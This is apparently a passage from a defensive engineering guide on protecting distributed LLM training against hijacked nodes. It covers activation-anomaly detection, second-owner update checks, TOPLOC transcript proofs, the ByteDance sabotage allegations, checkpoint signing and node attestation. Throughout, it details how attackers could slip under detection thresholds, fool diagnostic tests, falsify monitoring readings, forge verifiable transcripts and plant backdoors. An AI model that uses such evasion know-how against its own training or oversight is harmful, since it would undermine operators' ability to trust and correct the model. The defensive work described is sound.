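The experiment used one small model. The attacker had to know which layers its stage contained, and it held the only copy of that stage. In the example cluster, 32 nodes hold each stage, and each node updates only 1/32 of it if the replicas shard the optimizer state. An attacker there might need to control several nodes to produce the same effect.

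### How SENTINEL checks pipeline stages

SENTINEL, the method that Dolatabadi and colleagues developed, looks for activations that differ from what workers at the same stage normally send. Trusted verifier nodes sit between consecutive stages, and all activations and activation gradients pass through them. The method works as follows:

1. **Warm up.** Only trusted workers take part in the first 1,000 steps, while the verifiers record normal values.
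2. **Update a running average.** At each step, the verifier calculates mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)hₜ, where hₜ is the average of the activations that the stage's workers have just sent. In the main tests, β is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for activation gradients, which have their own running average.
3. **Measure distances.** The verifier compares each worker's message with the running average in four ways. It calculates the mean absolute difference, the squared difference after rescaling, the share of values with the opposite sign, and the difference between the two overall distributions of values.
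4. **Apply thresholds.** For each measure, the verifier finds the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of normal distances over the past 100 steps. It flags a worker if any distance is more than k interquartile ranges from the median. The usual starting value of k is 1.5, and the software adjusts it to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.
5. **Ban repeat offenders.** The verifier bans a worker after five violations, or at once if a distance is 100 times the threshold. After 100 clean steps, it cancels one violation.

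Flagged messages do not enter the running average. The verifier also alerts the verifiers at later stages, so that they don't flag honest workers for computing with corrupted inputs. In the backward pass, the affected workers receive the stored average gradient instead of the corrupted one, and training continues.

The running average made flagging much more accurate in a test where attackers sent outdated activations. All the workers flagged by the full method were malicious, but only 23% were when the method compared workers with just the current step's average.

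SENTINEL assumes that fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious. If the coordinator assigns nodes to stages at random, then with p stages and d replicas, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the number of bad nodes b satisfies

b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

For the example cluster and ε = 1%, this allows 24 bad nodes out of 128. The formula doesn't cover an attacker who learns the layout and then picks nodes from a single stage.

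A harder assumption to meet is that trusted nodes run the model's first layer and its last two. This is necessary because whoever runs those layers can manipulate the input text or the loss directly. In the example cluster, those layers belong to the first and last stages, so the operator would have to trust 64 of the 128 nodes from the start.

### What SENTINEL caught and missed

Most tests trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps, with eight replicas each split into 16 stages. The resulting 128 workers were simulated on a few eight-GPU servers. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious in the main tests, 37.5% in tests that mixed several attacks, and half in some longer runs where only one attacked at a time.

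| Attack | Malicious workers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Send zeros as activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Send activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Replace activations with noise in the normal range | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Replace activation gradients with noise in the normal range | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
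| Flip 1% of the signs in activation gradients | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model, often within seven steps. It also caught attackers who knew the method and kept their own running average to imitate normal values.

The check missed every worker that flipped signs in the activation gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too weak to detect have little effect, and the limit they prove on the damage shrinks with the detection threshold. But a training team would not consider a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 negligible, because it means that the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average.

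Accuracy also fell in harder tests. When 37.5% of the workers used a mixture of attacks, SENTINEL caught 92% of those workers, but about one in six of the workers it flagged was honest. In the test with the 4-billion-parameter model, it caught 69%, and the final loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. False alarms increased considerably when more than 60% of the malicious workers attacked at the same time.

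SENTINEL is designed to stop disruption and does not address backdoors. It would probably miss the attack that Ersoy and colleagues demonstrated, because each small parameter change should alter the activations only slightly and the thresholds adapt during training.

The verifiers need little computing power. At cloud prices, each costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a GPU worker. These figures don't include any slowdown from sending all traffic through an extra machine. In a data center the slowdown could be considerable, because each node in the example sends activations over eight 400-gigabit links and a verifier would have to keep up. The receiving node could run the checks instead, but a hijacked receiver could then falsely accuse an honest sender.

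### False updates from a shard owner

Robust aggregation gives the shard owner a good gradient but does not make the owner use it. Suppose the aggregated gradient for two parameters is (0.9, 0.1), the parameters are (2, 1), and the optimizer subtracts 0.01 times the gradient. The updated parameters should be (1.991, 0.999). If the owner sends (5, −3) instead, every replica continues from those values.

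A careful attacker would make much smaller changes. In the pipeline backdoor, the attacker did this by altering the stage's parameters directly. The owner can also falsify the momentum or variance in its optimizer state, which would distort later updates even if the owner calculated them correctly.

Checking the optimizer update takes little compute. Adam performs a few operations per parameter, whereas the forward and backward passes perform about six per parameter for every token in the batch, and a batch often contains millions of tokens. The operator can therefore give every shard a second owner on a different node. Both owners aggregate the same slice of gradients, perform the same update, and publish a hash of the new parameters and optimizer state.

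In the example cluster, each GPU would be the second owner of one other GPU's shard, which would take about 820 MB of extra memory. With slice-by-slice aggregation, each GPU would receive 12.7 GB per step instead of 8.5 GB, because it would collect two slices from the other replicas.

The nodes that receive the parameters should calculate the hash themselves. Otherwise, an owner could publish the correct hash and send false parameters to some replicas. If the two owners disagree, a third machine has to repeat the update to determine which is wrong.

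Without sharding, the replicas can compare hashes of their own updates, so no second owner is needed. A false update then stays within one replica, but the attacker can still spoil the final model if the cluster saves its checkpoints from that replica.

### Repeating the work

Comparing hashes works for parameters because every replica should hold the same ones. Activations and gradients differ between replicas because each replica processes different text, so to check them, another worker has to repeat the calculation on the same inputs.

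| Method | What it can check | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate computation | Everything a worker calculates | About half of the cluster's computing power | Two machines under the same attacker can agree on a false result |
| Random recomputation | A sample of the same work | The share of the work that machines repeat | Some false steps escape, and others do damage before a check finds them |
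| Comparing hashes across replicas | Parameters and optimizer state | Memory for the extra copies | Replicas have no matching activations or gradients to compare |

One scheme, which Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute to Lu and colleagues, pairs each worker with another that repeats its calculations. It catches every attack but halves the training speed. That might be acceptable for a short, sensitive fine-tuning job, but not for a three-month run on 1,024 GPUs.

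*Verde* (2025) uses refereed delegation. Several trainers run the same job, and if their results differ, a referee finds where they first diverged and settles the dispute by checking that small part. The method works as long as one trainer is honest, but the whole job must still be run more than once. *Verde* warns that the trainers should be unlikely to collude or suffer related faults, for example by using the same data center. In a single cluster, the operator can at least place the trainers in different racks and under different administrators.

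A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an alternative to repeating the work. It is designed to protect the original calculation, but it also has drawbacks and gaps in its protection.

### Why honest machines disagree

The order in which a GPU adds numbers can change the result because the GPU rounds after each addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1.

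GPUs split long sums among thousands of threads, and the order in which these finish can vary from run to run. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying the output of language models, lists several other causes of differences in results, including the GPU model, the NVIDIA software version, how a program implements attention (a main component of a Transformer block), and the number of GPUs that share a layer. The differences are usually tiny, but they can grow in later layers.

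A strict comparison of hashes would accuse honest workers whose results differ only because their GPUs added numbers in a different order. Deterministic kernels, GPU routines that always add in the same order, prevent this, but the checker must also use the same GPU model, software versions and division of layers among GPUs as the worker it checks.

Deterministic kernels can be slower because they rule out some of the fastest ways to divide up the work. The slowdown depends on the operations and the hardware, so the operator should time a few hundred steps with and without them. The slowdown affects every step, including the ones nobody checks. If it reduced the example cluster's speed by 10%, the operator would lose the equivalent of 102 GPUs, whereas recomputing 1% of the work takes only about ten.

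The optimizer update mostly avoids this overhead, because Adam handles each parameter separately and has no long sums to reorder. Two identical GPUs running the same software on the same gradient should produce the same bits.

For activations and gradients, the alternative is to accept small differences. The cluster then keeps its fastest kernels, but an attacker can hide changes within the tolerance.

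### How many false steps a random check misses

If a checker recomputes a random fraction p of a worker's steps, it misses all of k false steps with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If it recomputes 1% of steps, the probability of missing all of 100 false steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of catching at least one reaches 99% at 459 false steps.

| False steps | Escape if p = 1% | Escape if p = 1/32 | Escape if p = 10% |
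|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 4% | 0.003% |

Random checks therefore catch persistent attackers well but often miss occasional ones. The pipeline backdoor needed only ten false updates. If a shard owner made them, every replica would copy the altered parameters and compute correctly from them, so only those ten updates would fail a check. At p = 1%, all ten would go unchecked 90% of the time. The operator should use second owners to check every optimizer update and reserve random recomputation for the forward and backward passes, which take much more computation.

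Random checks can also come too late. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that some attacks ruin training within a few steps. Statistical tests such as SENTINEL's can catch many of these, while recomputation is better suited to small, sustained changes. The operator also needs a checkpoint from before the first corrupted step.

An ordinary training node should not recompute another node's work, because the extra load would delay the whole cluster. Four spare nodes, one for each stage, could do this instead. They would receive every parameter update, and each could recompute the work of one randomly chosen node per step. This would check 1/32 of the work and add about 3% to the hardware.

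The worker must not know in advance which steps will be checked, so the coordinator should choose them only after the worker has sent its results. The checker should also get the worker's inputs from the previous stage and its outputs from the next stage, since a hijacked worker could supply a matching pair of inputs and outputs that it never used in training.

### One-way roles for rollout workers

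In the reinforcement-learning phase of the example, each of the 64 rollout nodes supplies about 1/64 of the training data. A hijacked node can falsify both the transcripts and the rewards.

False rewards directly affect what the model learns. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times and learns to favor the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose four of 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. If a hijacked worker gives one wrong answer a score of 1, the average rises to about 0.31. That answer is now about 0.69 above average, so the model learns to produce more answers like it.

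Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a design that limits what an untrusted rollout worker can reach. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model over the internet, using rollout workers that members of the public contributed. The team kept the trainer and the validators under its own control. Data moved in one direction at a time:

1. The trainer sends new parameters to relay servers.
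2. Rollout workers download the parameters and compare their hash with the one the trainer published.
3. The workers generate transcripts and upload them as files.
4. Validators check the files, and the trainer reads only the ones they accept. The system removes any worker whose file fails.

Workers cannot call functions on the trainer, and the design does not use Ray. The team considered letting workers pass parameters directly to one another but decided this would expose them to attacks from their peers. The relay servers limit each worker's request rate and accept traffic only from active workers.

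Because parameters take time to distribute, workers generate transcripts with a slightly outdated model. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a delay of up to four steps did not reduce rewards during training. The example cluster could use the same design with much shorter delays. Its rollout nodes would need permission only to read parameters and write to the data buffer.

### Checking which model wrote a transcript

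A validator also has to establish that the transcript came from the right model. Generating it again would be slow, and small numerical differences could lead to different text. TOPLOC avoids both problems by checking the model's internal values:

1. While generating text, the worker looks at the output of the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and picks the 128 largest values.
2. It encodes their positions and sizes in a proof of 258 bytes and submits this with the transcript.
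3. The validator runs the claimed model on the finished transcript. It can process all the tokens at once, so this is up to 100 times faster than generating them one by one.
4. The validator compares its own values with those in the proof and accepts small differences.

The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Computers store each number as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The validator rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much.

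In tests on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, honest workers never had more than 28 exponent mismatches, even with different GPUs and attention software. Altering the prompt produced at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model produced at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore report perfect accuracy with no false alarms. In Jaghouar and colleagues' training run, producing the proofs slowed text generation by about 1%. Validators usually finished within a minute because they checked only a random part of the submitted data.

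TOPLOC has an important gap. It shows that the worker ran the right model on the transcript, but not that the model chose the words. A worker can generate text with a smaller model, or write it by hand, then run the right model on the result and submit a valid proof. Jaghouar and colleagues added several checks to make this harder:

- **Token probabilities.** The validator looks at how likely the right model was to choose each token. Text from a smaller model contains too many unlikely ones.
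- **Endings.** A transcript must reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.
- **Questions.** A formula based on the worker's address and the step number selects the questions, so a worker cannot choose easy ones.
- **Files.** Each file must have the right format, so that it cannot crash the trainer.

A hijacked worker could still insert a short sentence into a transcript of several thousand tokens without changing the overall probabilities much. It could also generate many honest answers and submit only the ones that suit the attacker, since each would have a valid proof.

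Small changes to the model are also hard to detect, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge for slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check, grail Proof, that records a short code for every token instead of every 32nd. It is meant to reject transcripts from outdated or modified versions of the model. An operator can test this by submitting transcripts from the previous checkpoint and from a lightly fine-tuned copy.

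### Rewards and tool output

A valid proof doesn't show that the reward is correct. The reward check that Jaghouar and colleagues describe only tests whether the value is within a set range. Their task rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a false 1 would pass. A trusted machine should therefore recalculate the reward. This takes little compute for mathematics, where a program compares the final answer with the known one. For coding tasks, the machine has to run the model's code against the tests, so it should do this in a sandbox away from the training nodes.

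Correct scoring still leaves some false transcripts in the data. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) considers a system in which every node can score the others' answers, and notes that the nodes may have only the final result to check against. A transcript with the right final number then earns the full reward even if a hijacked worker has added false statements to the reasoning.

Tasks that use a terminal create another problem, because part of the transcript comes from the terminal, not the model. A hijacked worker can invent an error message or a successful test result, let the real model respond to it, and produce a valid proof for the whole transcript. The validator knows the original question but not what the terminal returned. The operator can solve this by running the terminal on a separate node that sends its own record of the output to the validator. This also stops code written by the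 model from running on the machine that generates the transcripts and their proofs.

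## Removing a bad worker and returning to a clean checkpoint

A check may expose a bad worker only after its false numbers have reached the model. The operator then has to remove the worker and restart training from a checkpoint the worker never influenced. This is harder if the attacker has also changed files that healthy machines load.

### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with the training of AI models. Social media posts had claimed that the interference involved 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said its online business, commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

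ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (US$1.1 million) and a public apology. An internal notice accused the intern of tampering with code to disrupt a research project because he was unhappy with how his team shared its resources (Chen, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*). The company said the tampering took place in June and July (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024).

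According to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), the court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

Tian Keyu and his former colleagues disagree about what he did. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, quotes Tian as saying that he stopped or stalled another intern's jobs about five times over ten days. Former colleagues responded with a document claiming that the interference lasted from March to the end of July and affected two projects.

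Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarizes the colleagues' technical claims and notes that they come from one side only. The colleagues allege that he altered a shared cache, changed a PyTorch library inside a node's container, made the monitoring software show normal gradient norms while the real ones were too large, and left a way to pass commands through shared storage. An earlier report by his accusers, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, also alleges that he modified checkpoints.

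The press accounts of ByteDance's notice mention tampered code but not checkpoints, and the reported ruling does not settle the technical claims. The claims are still useful to a designer because each describes a plausible way for damage to continue after the attacker loses access.

### Where a compromise survives

Reinstalling a hijacked node does not remove changes that the attacker made elsewhere. These are the main places to look:

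- **Checkpoints.** Besides altered parameters or optimizer state, a checkpoint may contain code that takes over every worker that loads it.
- **Job images.** A replacement node that starts from an altered container image runs the attacker's version of the training software from the first step.
- **Caches.** Training jobs save prepared text, precomputed features and compiled GPU routines so that they don't have to produce them again. Later jobs often reuse these files without checking them.
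- **Other shared files.** Start-up scripts and configuration files can restore an attacker's access each time a job begins.

Training nodes should not have permission to change images. The coordinator should identify each approved image by its hash, because someone could point a name such as "latest" at another image. Each job should have its own caches, which the operator should delete after an incident and rebuild from trusted data.

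Statistical checks are a poor substitute for hashes here. The former colleagues claim that the altered cache contained noise but kept a normal overall scale, so routine monitoring showed nothing unusual. Comparing the files with hashes recorded when the cache was built would have exposed any change.

### Safer checkpoint files

Many PyTorch checkpoints use pickle, which is as risky here as in RPCs. A tensor-only format removes this risk. Safetensors, a widely used example, stores a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. Resuming training also requires the step number, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators, which the software can save as plain typed fields. Engineers should convert old pickle checkpoints in a sandbox, because the danger comes from opening the old file.

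A tensor-only file can still contain false numbers, and someone can still replace it. A signed manifest addresses the replacement. It is a list of all the files in a checkpoint, with a digital signature that other machines can verify. The example cluster could produce one as follows:

1. Each worker writes its own shard of the checkpoint and reports the file's hash.
2. A checkpoint service, on a machine that runs no model code, reads the files and calculates the hashes itself.
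3. If each shard has a second owner, the service also checks that both owners calculated the same parameters and optimizer state.
4. The service signs a manifest with the run's name, the step, the approved image, and the size and hash of every file.
5. At a restart, each worker verifies the signature and the hashes before loading anything.

At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the example's model is about 840 GB, so reading one every 30 minutes is a light load for the service, at less than half a gigabyte per second. The signature proves only that the files have not changed since the service signed them. If a hijacked worker saved bad numbers and the third step missed them, the signature on the manifest will still be valid.

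Write-once storage protects saved checkpoints by blocking any change or deletion until a set date. A worker's storage credential should only let it create its own shard of the current checkpoint and read the approved checkpoint at a restart. Each GPU's shard is about 820 MB, so the storage system can reject larger files. Without that cap, a hijacked worker could fill the storage with files that nobody can delete. A separate service, with credentials that no training node holds, should remove expired checkpoints.

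In a recent Beijing criminal case reported in Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), an engineer used old credentials to log in to a server cluster that his department had given up, then deleted another department's files with administrator rights. The command ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed, and it erased 89 terabytes, including training data. Closing his old account would have prevented the login, and write-once storage would have protected the files unless his rights also covered the storage system's settings.

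### How ByteRobust finds faulty machines

Wan and colleagues give the most detailed public account of detection at scale. They describe ByteRobust, the system ByteDance uses to keep large training jobs running. ByteRobust detects a crashed network card within 30 seconds and a lost GPU within 10 seconds, whereas PyTorch's timeout would take about 10 minutes. It also raises an alarm if the loss or the gradient norm rises fivefold or becomes NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation).

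If an alarm does not point to a particular machine, ByteRobust stops the job and tries a series of remedies:

1. **Test the hardware.** The software runs NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, then tests communication within and between machines. After a NaN, every machine also runs one training step of a small reference model on fixed input, and the software removes any machine whose output is not identical to the expected result.
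2. **Restart.** If every test passes, the software assumes the fault was temporary.
3. **Undo recent code changes.** If the job fails again, the software returns to an earlier version of the training code.
4. **Replay the job in small groups.** If the job still fails, the machines run a shortened version of the model in two different groupings.

The replay needs only two rounds. Suppose node 77 of the example cluster is faulty, with nodes numbered from 0. In the first round, the 128 nodes form 32 groups of four consecutive nodes, and the group containing nodes 76 to 79 fails. In the second round, each group contains four nodes spaced 32 apart, and the group containing nodes 13, 45, 77 and 109 fails, which leaves node 77 as the only node in both failed groups.

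In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, removing machines that the live checks had identified fixed 32.5% of failures. Simple restarts fixed 22.7%, undoing code changes fixed 9.2%, and only 1.2% required a replay. With ByteRobust, up to 97% of a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs was productive training time. That run's model had more than 70 billion parameters, about the same as the example's, but its cluster was over nine times larger.

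Some faults still took a long time to resolve. A NaN took 71 minutes on average, compared with 93 seconds for a CUDA error, a common type of GPU failure. ByteRobust also often removes more machines than necessary. When a job hangs, it may remove a whole pipeline group of, say, eight machines, although usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept this because thousands of other GPUs would otherwise sit idle while engineers looked for the exact cause.

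### Silent data corruption in language models

At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool found only 70% of silent data corruption cases, so a machine that passes the test may still be faulty.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that a fault on one machine can cause brief spikes in the loss, spread NaN values, or permanently change the course of training. Other faults looked like harmless noise. In tests on LLaMA models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, detecting potentially harmful updates and recomputing the latest step effectively limited the damage.

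The location of an error also matters, mainly in the forward pass. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into Transformer training. In the forward pass, the lasting damage came from errors in calculating queries and keys, the values a model compares to decide which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one. In the backward pass, the damage depended mostly on the scale of the gradients and much less on where the error occurred.

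Their protection method therefore recomputes the query and key calculations and monitors or rescales other values. On Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, training stayed close to an error-free run and took 1.65% to 6.76% longer. The same slowdown in the example cluster would waste roughly the work of 17 to 69 GPUs, which is far less computation than duplicating all the work. However, both studies used models at least 50 times smaller than the example's, so an operator should repeat the tests at a larger scale before relying on the results.

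### Why these methods can miss an attacker

An attacker can stay below thresholds meant for accidents. If the gradient norm is usually 1 and the alarm goes off at 5, the attacker can raise it to 3 at every step without being detected by the alarm. A threshold of 2 would leave the attacker less room but would also stop the run for ordinary bad batches.

Unlike a broken chip, an attacker who controls the host can also evade diagnostic tests by recognizing NVIDIA's tool or a standard reference model and returning correct results until the test ends. ByteRobust would then treat the fault as temporary and restart the job with the hijacked machine still in it. To prevent this, the operator should count unexplained failures for each node and remove a node after the second or third, even if it passes every test.

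The hijacked machine may also supply the readings that the alarms depend on, as the former ByteDance colleagues allege happened with gradient norms. In the example cluster, the GPUs that aggregate the gradients can calculate each replica's norm from the slices they receive. A hijacked worker then can't misreport the size of its gradient, though it can still send a bad one.

Hardware faults usually affect one machine at a time, so ByteRobust keeps few spares. It reserves enough to cover 99% of expected simultaneous failures, which is two spares for a job on 128 machines. But an attacker with one stolen administrator password could take over 20 machines in an afternoon, and two spares would not be enough to replace a single four-machine replica.

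An insider can also follow the investigation. According to Huxiu's summary of the allegations, the intern attended the daily debugging meetings and was in the chat group where engineers discussed what they would test next. Once sabotage seems possible, the operator should share debugging plans only with a small group.

### Evicting a node

When the evidence suggests a compromise, the order of the steps matters:

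1. **Revoke the credentials.** The attacker may have copied them and could use the copies from another machine after the node goes offline. The operator should cancel the node's certificates and storage tokens, replace any secret it shared with other nodes, and close the user accounts involved.
2. **Cut the network.** Revoking a certificate often leaves existing connections open. The operator should block the node at the switches on all four networks, leaving only a controlled route for investigators. Training cannot continue without the node, so the coordinator should stop the other workers at once instead of letting them wait for a timeout. It should also suspend the deletion of old checkpoints.
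3. **Preserve the evidence.** The node should stay powered on until investigators have copied its memory, since switching it off erases the contents. They also need its disks and firmware, along with login, storage and switch logs from other machines, because an attacker with control of the host could have altered the local ones.
4. **Replace the node.** The spare should start from the approved image with empty caches and a new identity. The old node must not return to the pool until the operator has restored its firmware from a trusted source.
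5. **Choose the restart point.** The run should resume from the newest checkpoint that predates the compromise.

Investigators can examine the isolated node while the other 127 nodes and a spare resume training. If no spare is available, the operator can drop the node's replica and continue with the other 31 replicas, which reduces the batch size by about 3%.

The ByteDance accusers' account shows why outside records are valuable. iFeng reports that, according to their document, the team found the altered library on 30 July 2024 and then found that only the machine's owners and the intern had logged in to it. The document also claims that his scripts restored the original dates on changed files, so investigators should compare file hashes instead of dates.

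Fast restart methods can leave an attacker's changes in place. ByteRobust can update the training code without rebuilding each machine's software environment. For a job on 128 machines, this took 46 seconds, compared with 454 seconds to set up the whole job again. The faster method suits routine updates, but it would preserve a library that someone had altered inside a container. Setting up everything again would use about 116 more GPU-hours on the example cluster, which is a small amount of compute to lose after a suspected intrusion.

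### How far to roll back

The amount of lost work depends on how often the cluster saves a checkpoint and how long the compromise goes unnoticed. Suppose the example cluster saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and detects a compromise after two hours. In the worst case, the compromise begins just before a new checkpoint:

- 12:00: the cluster saves a clean checkpoint.
- 12:29: the attacker takes over a worker.
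- 12:30, 13:00, 13:30 and 14:00: the cluster saves four checkpoints that may be corrupted.
- 14:29: the operator detects the compromise.

The cluster has to return to the 12:00 checkpoint, so it loses almost 2.5 hours of work on 1,024 GPUs, or just under 2.5 × 1,024 = 2,560 GPU-hours. It must keep at least five checkpoints, the four suspect ones and the clean one before them. If it kept only the latest three, no clean copy would remain.

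If the cluster saves checkpoints at an interval I and detects a bad worker after a delay D, returning to a clean checkpoint loses at most D + I of training. The cluster must keep D/I + 1 checkpoints, with D/I rounded up.

| Time before detection | Most GPU-hours lost | Checkpoints needed | Storage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2,560 | 5 | 4.2 TB |
| 1 day | 25,088 | 49 | 41 TB |
| 60 days | 1,475,072 | 2,881 | 2.4 PB |

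The GPU-hour figures exclude time spent on diagnosis and restarting. Saving checkpoints more often would help very little, because most of the loss comes from the detection delay. Checkpoints every ten minutes would reduce the loss in the two-hour case only from 2,560 to 2,219 GPU-hours.

Tampering could go undetected for 60 days. ByteDance says the tampering in its case took place in June and July. Keeping every checkpoint for that long would waste storage, so the operator could keep all of them for two days and then one per day for the rest of the run. This takes about 160 terabytes for a three-month run, but a restart point more than two days old may be up to a day earlier than necessary.

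Training has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the compromise began, which may be long before the first alarm. To estimate when it began, investigators can look for the earliest suspicious login, altered file or mismatched hash. If they are unsure, going back one more checkpoint means repeating another 512 GPU-hours of training, much less than they would lose if they discovered a week later that the chosen checkpoint was corrupted.

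The restarted run can also help date the attack. If the training software always produces identical bits from the same inputs, the new run should reproduce the old checkpoints exactly until the attacker first changed something. Comparing the hashes in the old and new manifests identifies the interval in which this happened and takes almost no extra work.

### Copying state from a live peer

Some systems avoid rollbacks by copying state from a machine that is still running. With torchft, a fault-tolerance library for PyTorch, the remaining replicas can continue after one fails. When the failed replica returns, it copies the current parameters and optimizer state from an up-to-date peer. This works well after a crash and loses very little training progress.

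After a compromise, restoring a worker by copying parameters from a peer replica can spread the damage, because an up-to-date replica may still hold incorrect parameters. If the peer is hijacked, it can send altered parameters, and the cluster then has two bad replicas. An attacker who can make healthy replicas crash could repeat this until the bad replicas outnumber the good ones.

The 32 replicas should hold identical parameters, so a returning replica can request a parameter hash from each and accept only a state whose hash matches the majority. This exposes a single false copy. The check fails if corrupted gradients or a malicious shard owner has already changed every replica, because the hashes will all agree. In that case, only an older checkpoint contains the correct state.

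ByteRobust also backs up each machine's state in the main memory of a machine from a different parallel group, so the software can remove a whole group without losing both copies. Saving a copy at every step reduced training speed by less than 0.9%. But the software restores the latest available copy, which cannot undo an attack that began two hours earlier. A hijacked machine could also alter the backup it holds for another machine.

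The example cluster therefore needs two kinds of checkpoint. Copies in peers' memory are suitable for recovering from crashes with a known cause, provided the coordinator records their hashes. If the operator suspects an attack, the cluster should restart from a signed checkpoint in write-once storage, even though this takes longer and loses more work.

### Recovery by role in reinforcement learning

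In reinforcement learning, the machines hold very different kinds of state, so restarting all of them after one failure would waste a lot of work. Role-based recovery restarts only the part that failed.

| Role | After a crash | Additional steps after a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout worker | Start a replacement and download the current parameters | Set aside every transcript the old worker produced |
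| Trainer | Restore the latest state while rollout workers wait | Return to a clean checkpoint and discard transcripts from later versions of the model |
| Data buffer | Reload the saved transcripts | Check their hashes and discard any that someone could have altered |
| Reward or terminal node | Repeat the unfinished tests | Recalculate the rewards and discard transcripts that contain the node's output |

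A rollout worker is the easiest kind of worker to replace because it holds no unique part of the model. After a compromise, it is harder to determine whether the trainer has already trained the model on the worker's transcripts. The data buffer should therefore label each transcript with the worker's identity, the model version, and the training step that used it.

Suppose an attacker takes over a rollout worker at 10:10, the trainer saves a checkpoint at 10:30, and the trainer first uses one of the worker's false transcripts at 10:40. If the worker could influence the trainer only through transcripts, the 10:30 checkpoint is clean even though the trainer saved it after the attack began. If the trainer had not yet used any of the false transcripts, the operator could delete them and continue training without rolling back.

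Transcripts that honest workers produced between the clean checkpoint and the rollback may be unsafe to reuse, because those workers were running the corrupted model. If the attacker had planted a backdoor, the transcripts could contain the same behavior, and training the clean model on them could put it back. Discarding them, however, means losing work that used half the cluster's compute.

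## Admitting nodes by identity and remote attestation

A clean checkpoint is of little use if the replacement node that loads it is also compromised. Before admitting a node, the operator needs to know which machine it is, what firmware and software it has loaded, and which job and role it may take. Each of these needs its own check, because a server from the operator's own inventory may be running altered firmware, and one with unaltered firmware may not be authorized to join a particular run.

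### Why addresses, hostnames and join tokens are not enough

An IP address shows only where a connection appears to come from, and another machine on the same network can often take over that address. A hostname is no more reliable, because a machine usually reports its own name. Neither shows what software is on the machine.

A join token is a secret that a new machine presents to enter the cluster. SPIRE, an open-source system that issues identities to machines and programs, supports join tokens. According to SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE*, the server generates a token, an administrator passes it to the SPIRE agent on the new machine, and the server exchanges it for a certificate. Join tokens work on any Linux machine, so they are convenient for a test cluster.

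But the token proves only that the caller knows the secret. Teleport, a company whose software controls access to servers, warns that attackers can steal such tokens and suggests making them valid for only an hour or so. If the example cluster used a shared token, an attacker who found it in an installation script could register a laptop as a training node. A single-use token would limit the attacker to one machine, but the operator still wouldn't know what software that machine had loaded.

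### The attestation sequence

Remote attestation replaces the shared secret with hardware-signed evidence. *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, defines three roles. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party acts on the result. In the example cluster, a new node is the attester, a small dedicated service is the verifier, and the coordinator, the storage system and the other nodes are relying parties.

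A typical sequence has seven steps:

1. **Hardware key.** The manufacturer puts a private key in a chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Ordinary software on the machine cannot read the private key.
2. **Measured boot.** Each piece of startup software hashes the next piece before running it, and the chip records the hash, known as a measurement.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
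4. **Signed report.** The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and the hash of a public key that the node has just generated.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature, the certificate chain and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of approved firmware and software.
6. **Policy decision.** The verifier applies the operator's other rules, such as a minimum firmware version.
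7. **Certificate.** If the node passes, an issuer signs a short-lived certificate for the node's new public key.

In measured boot, the chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

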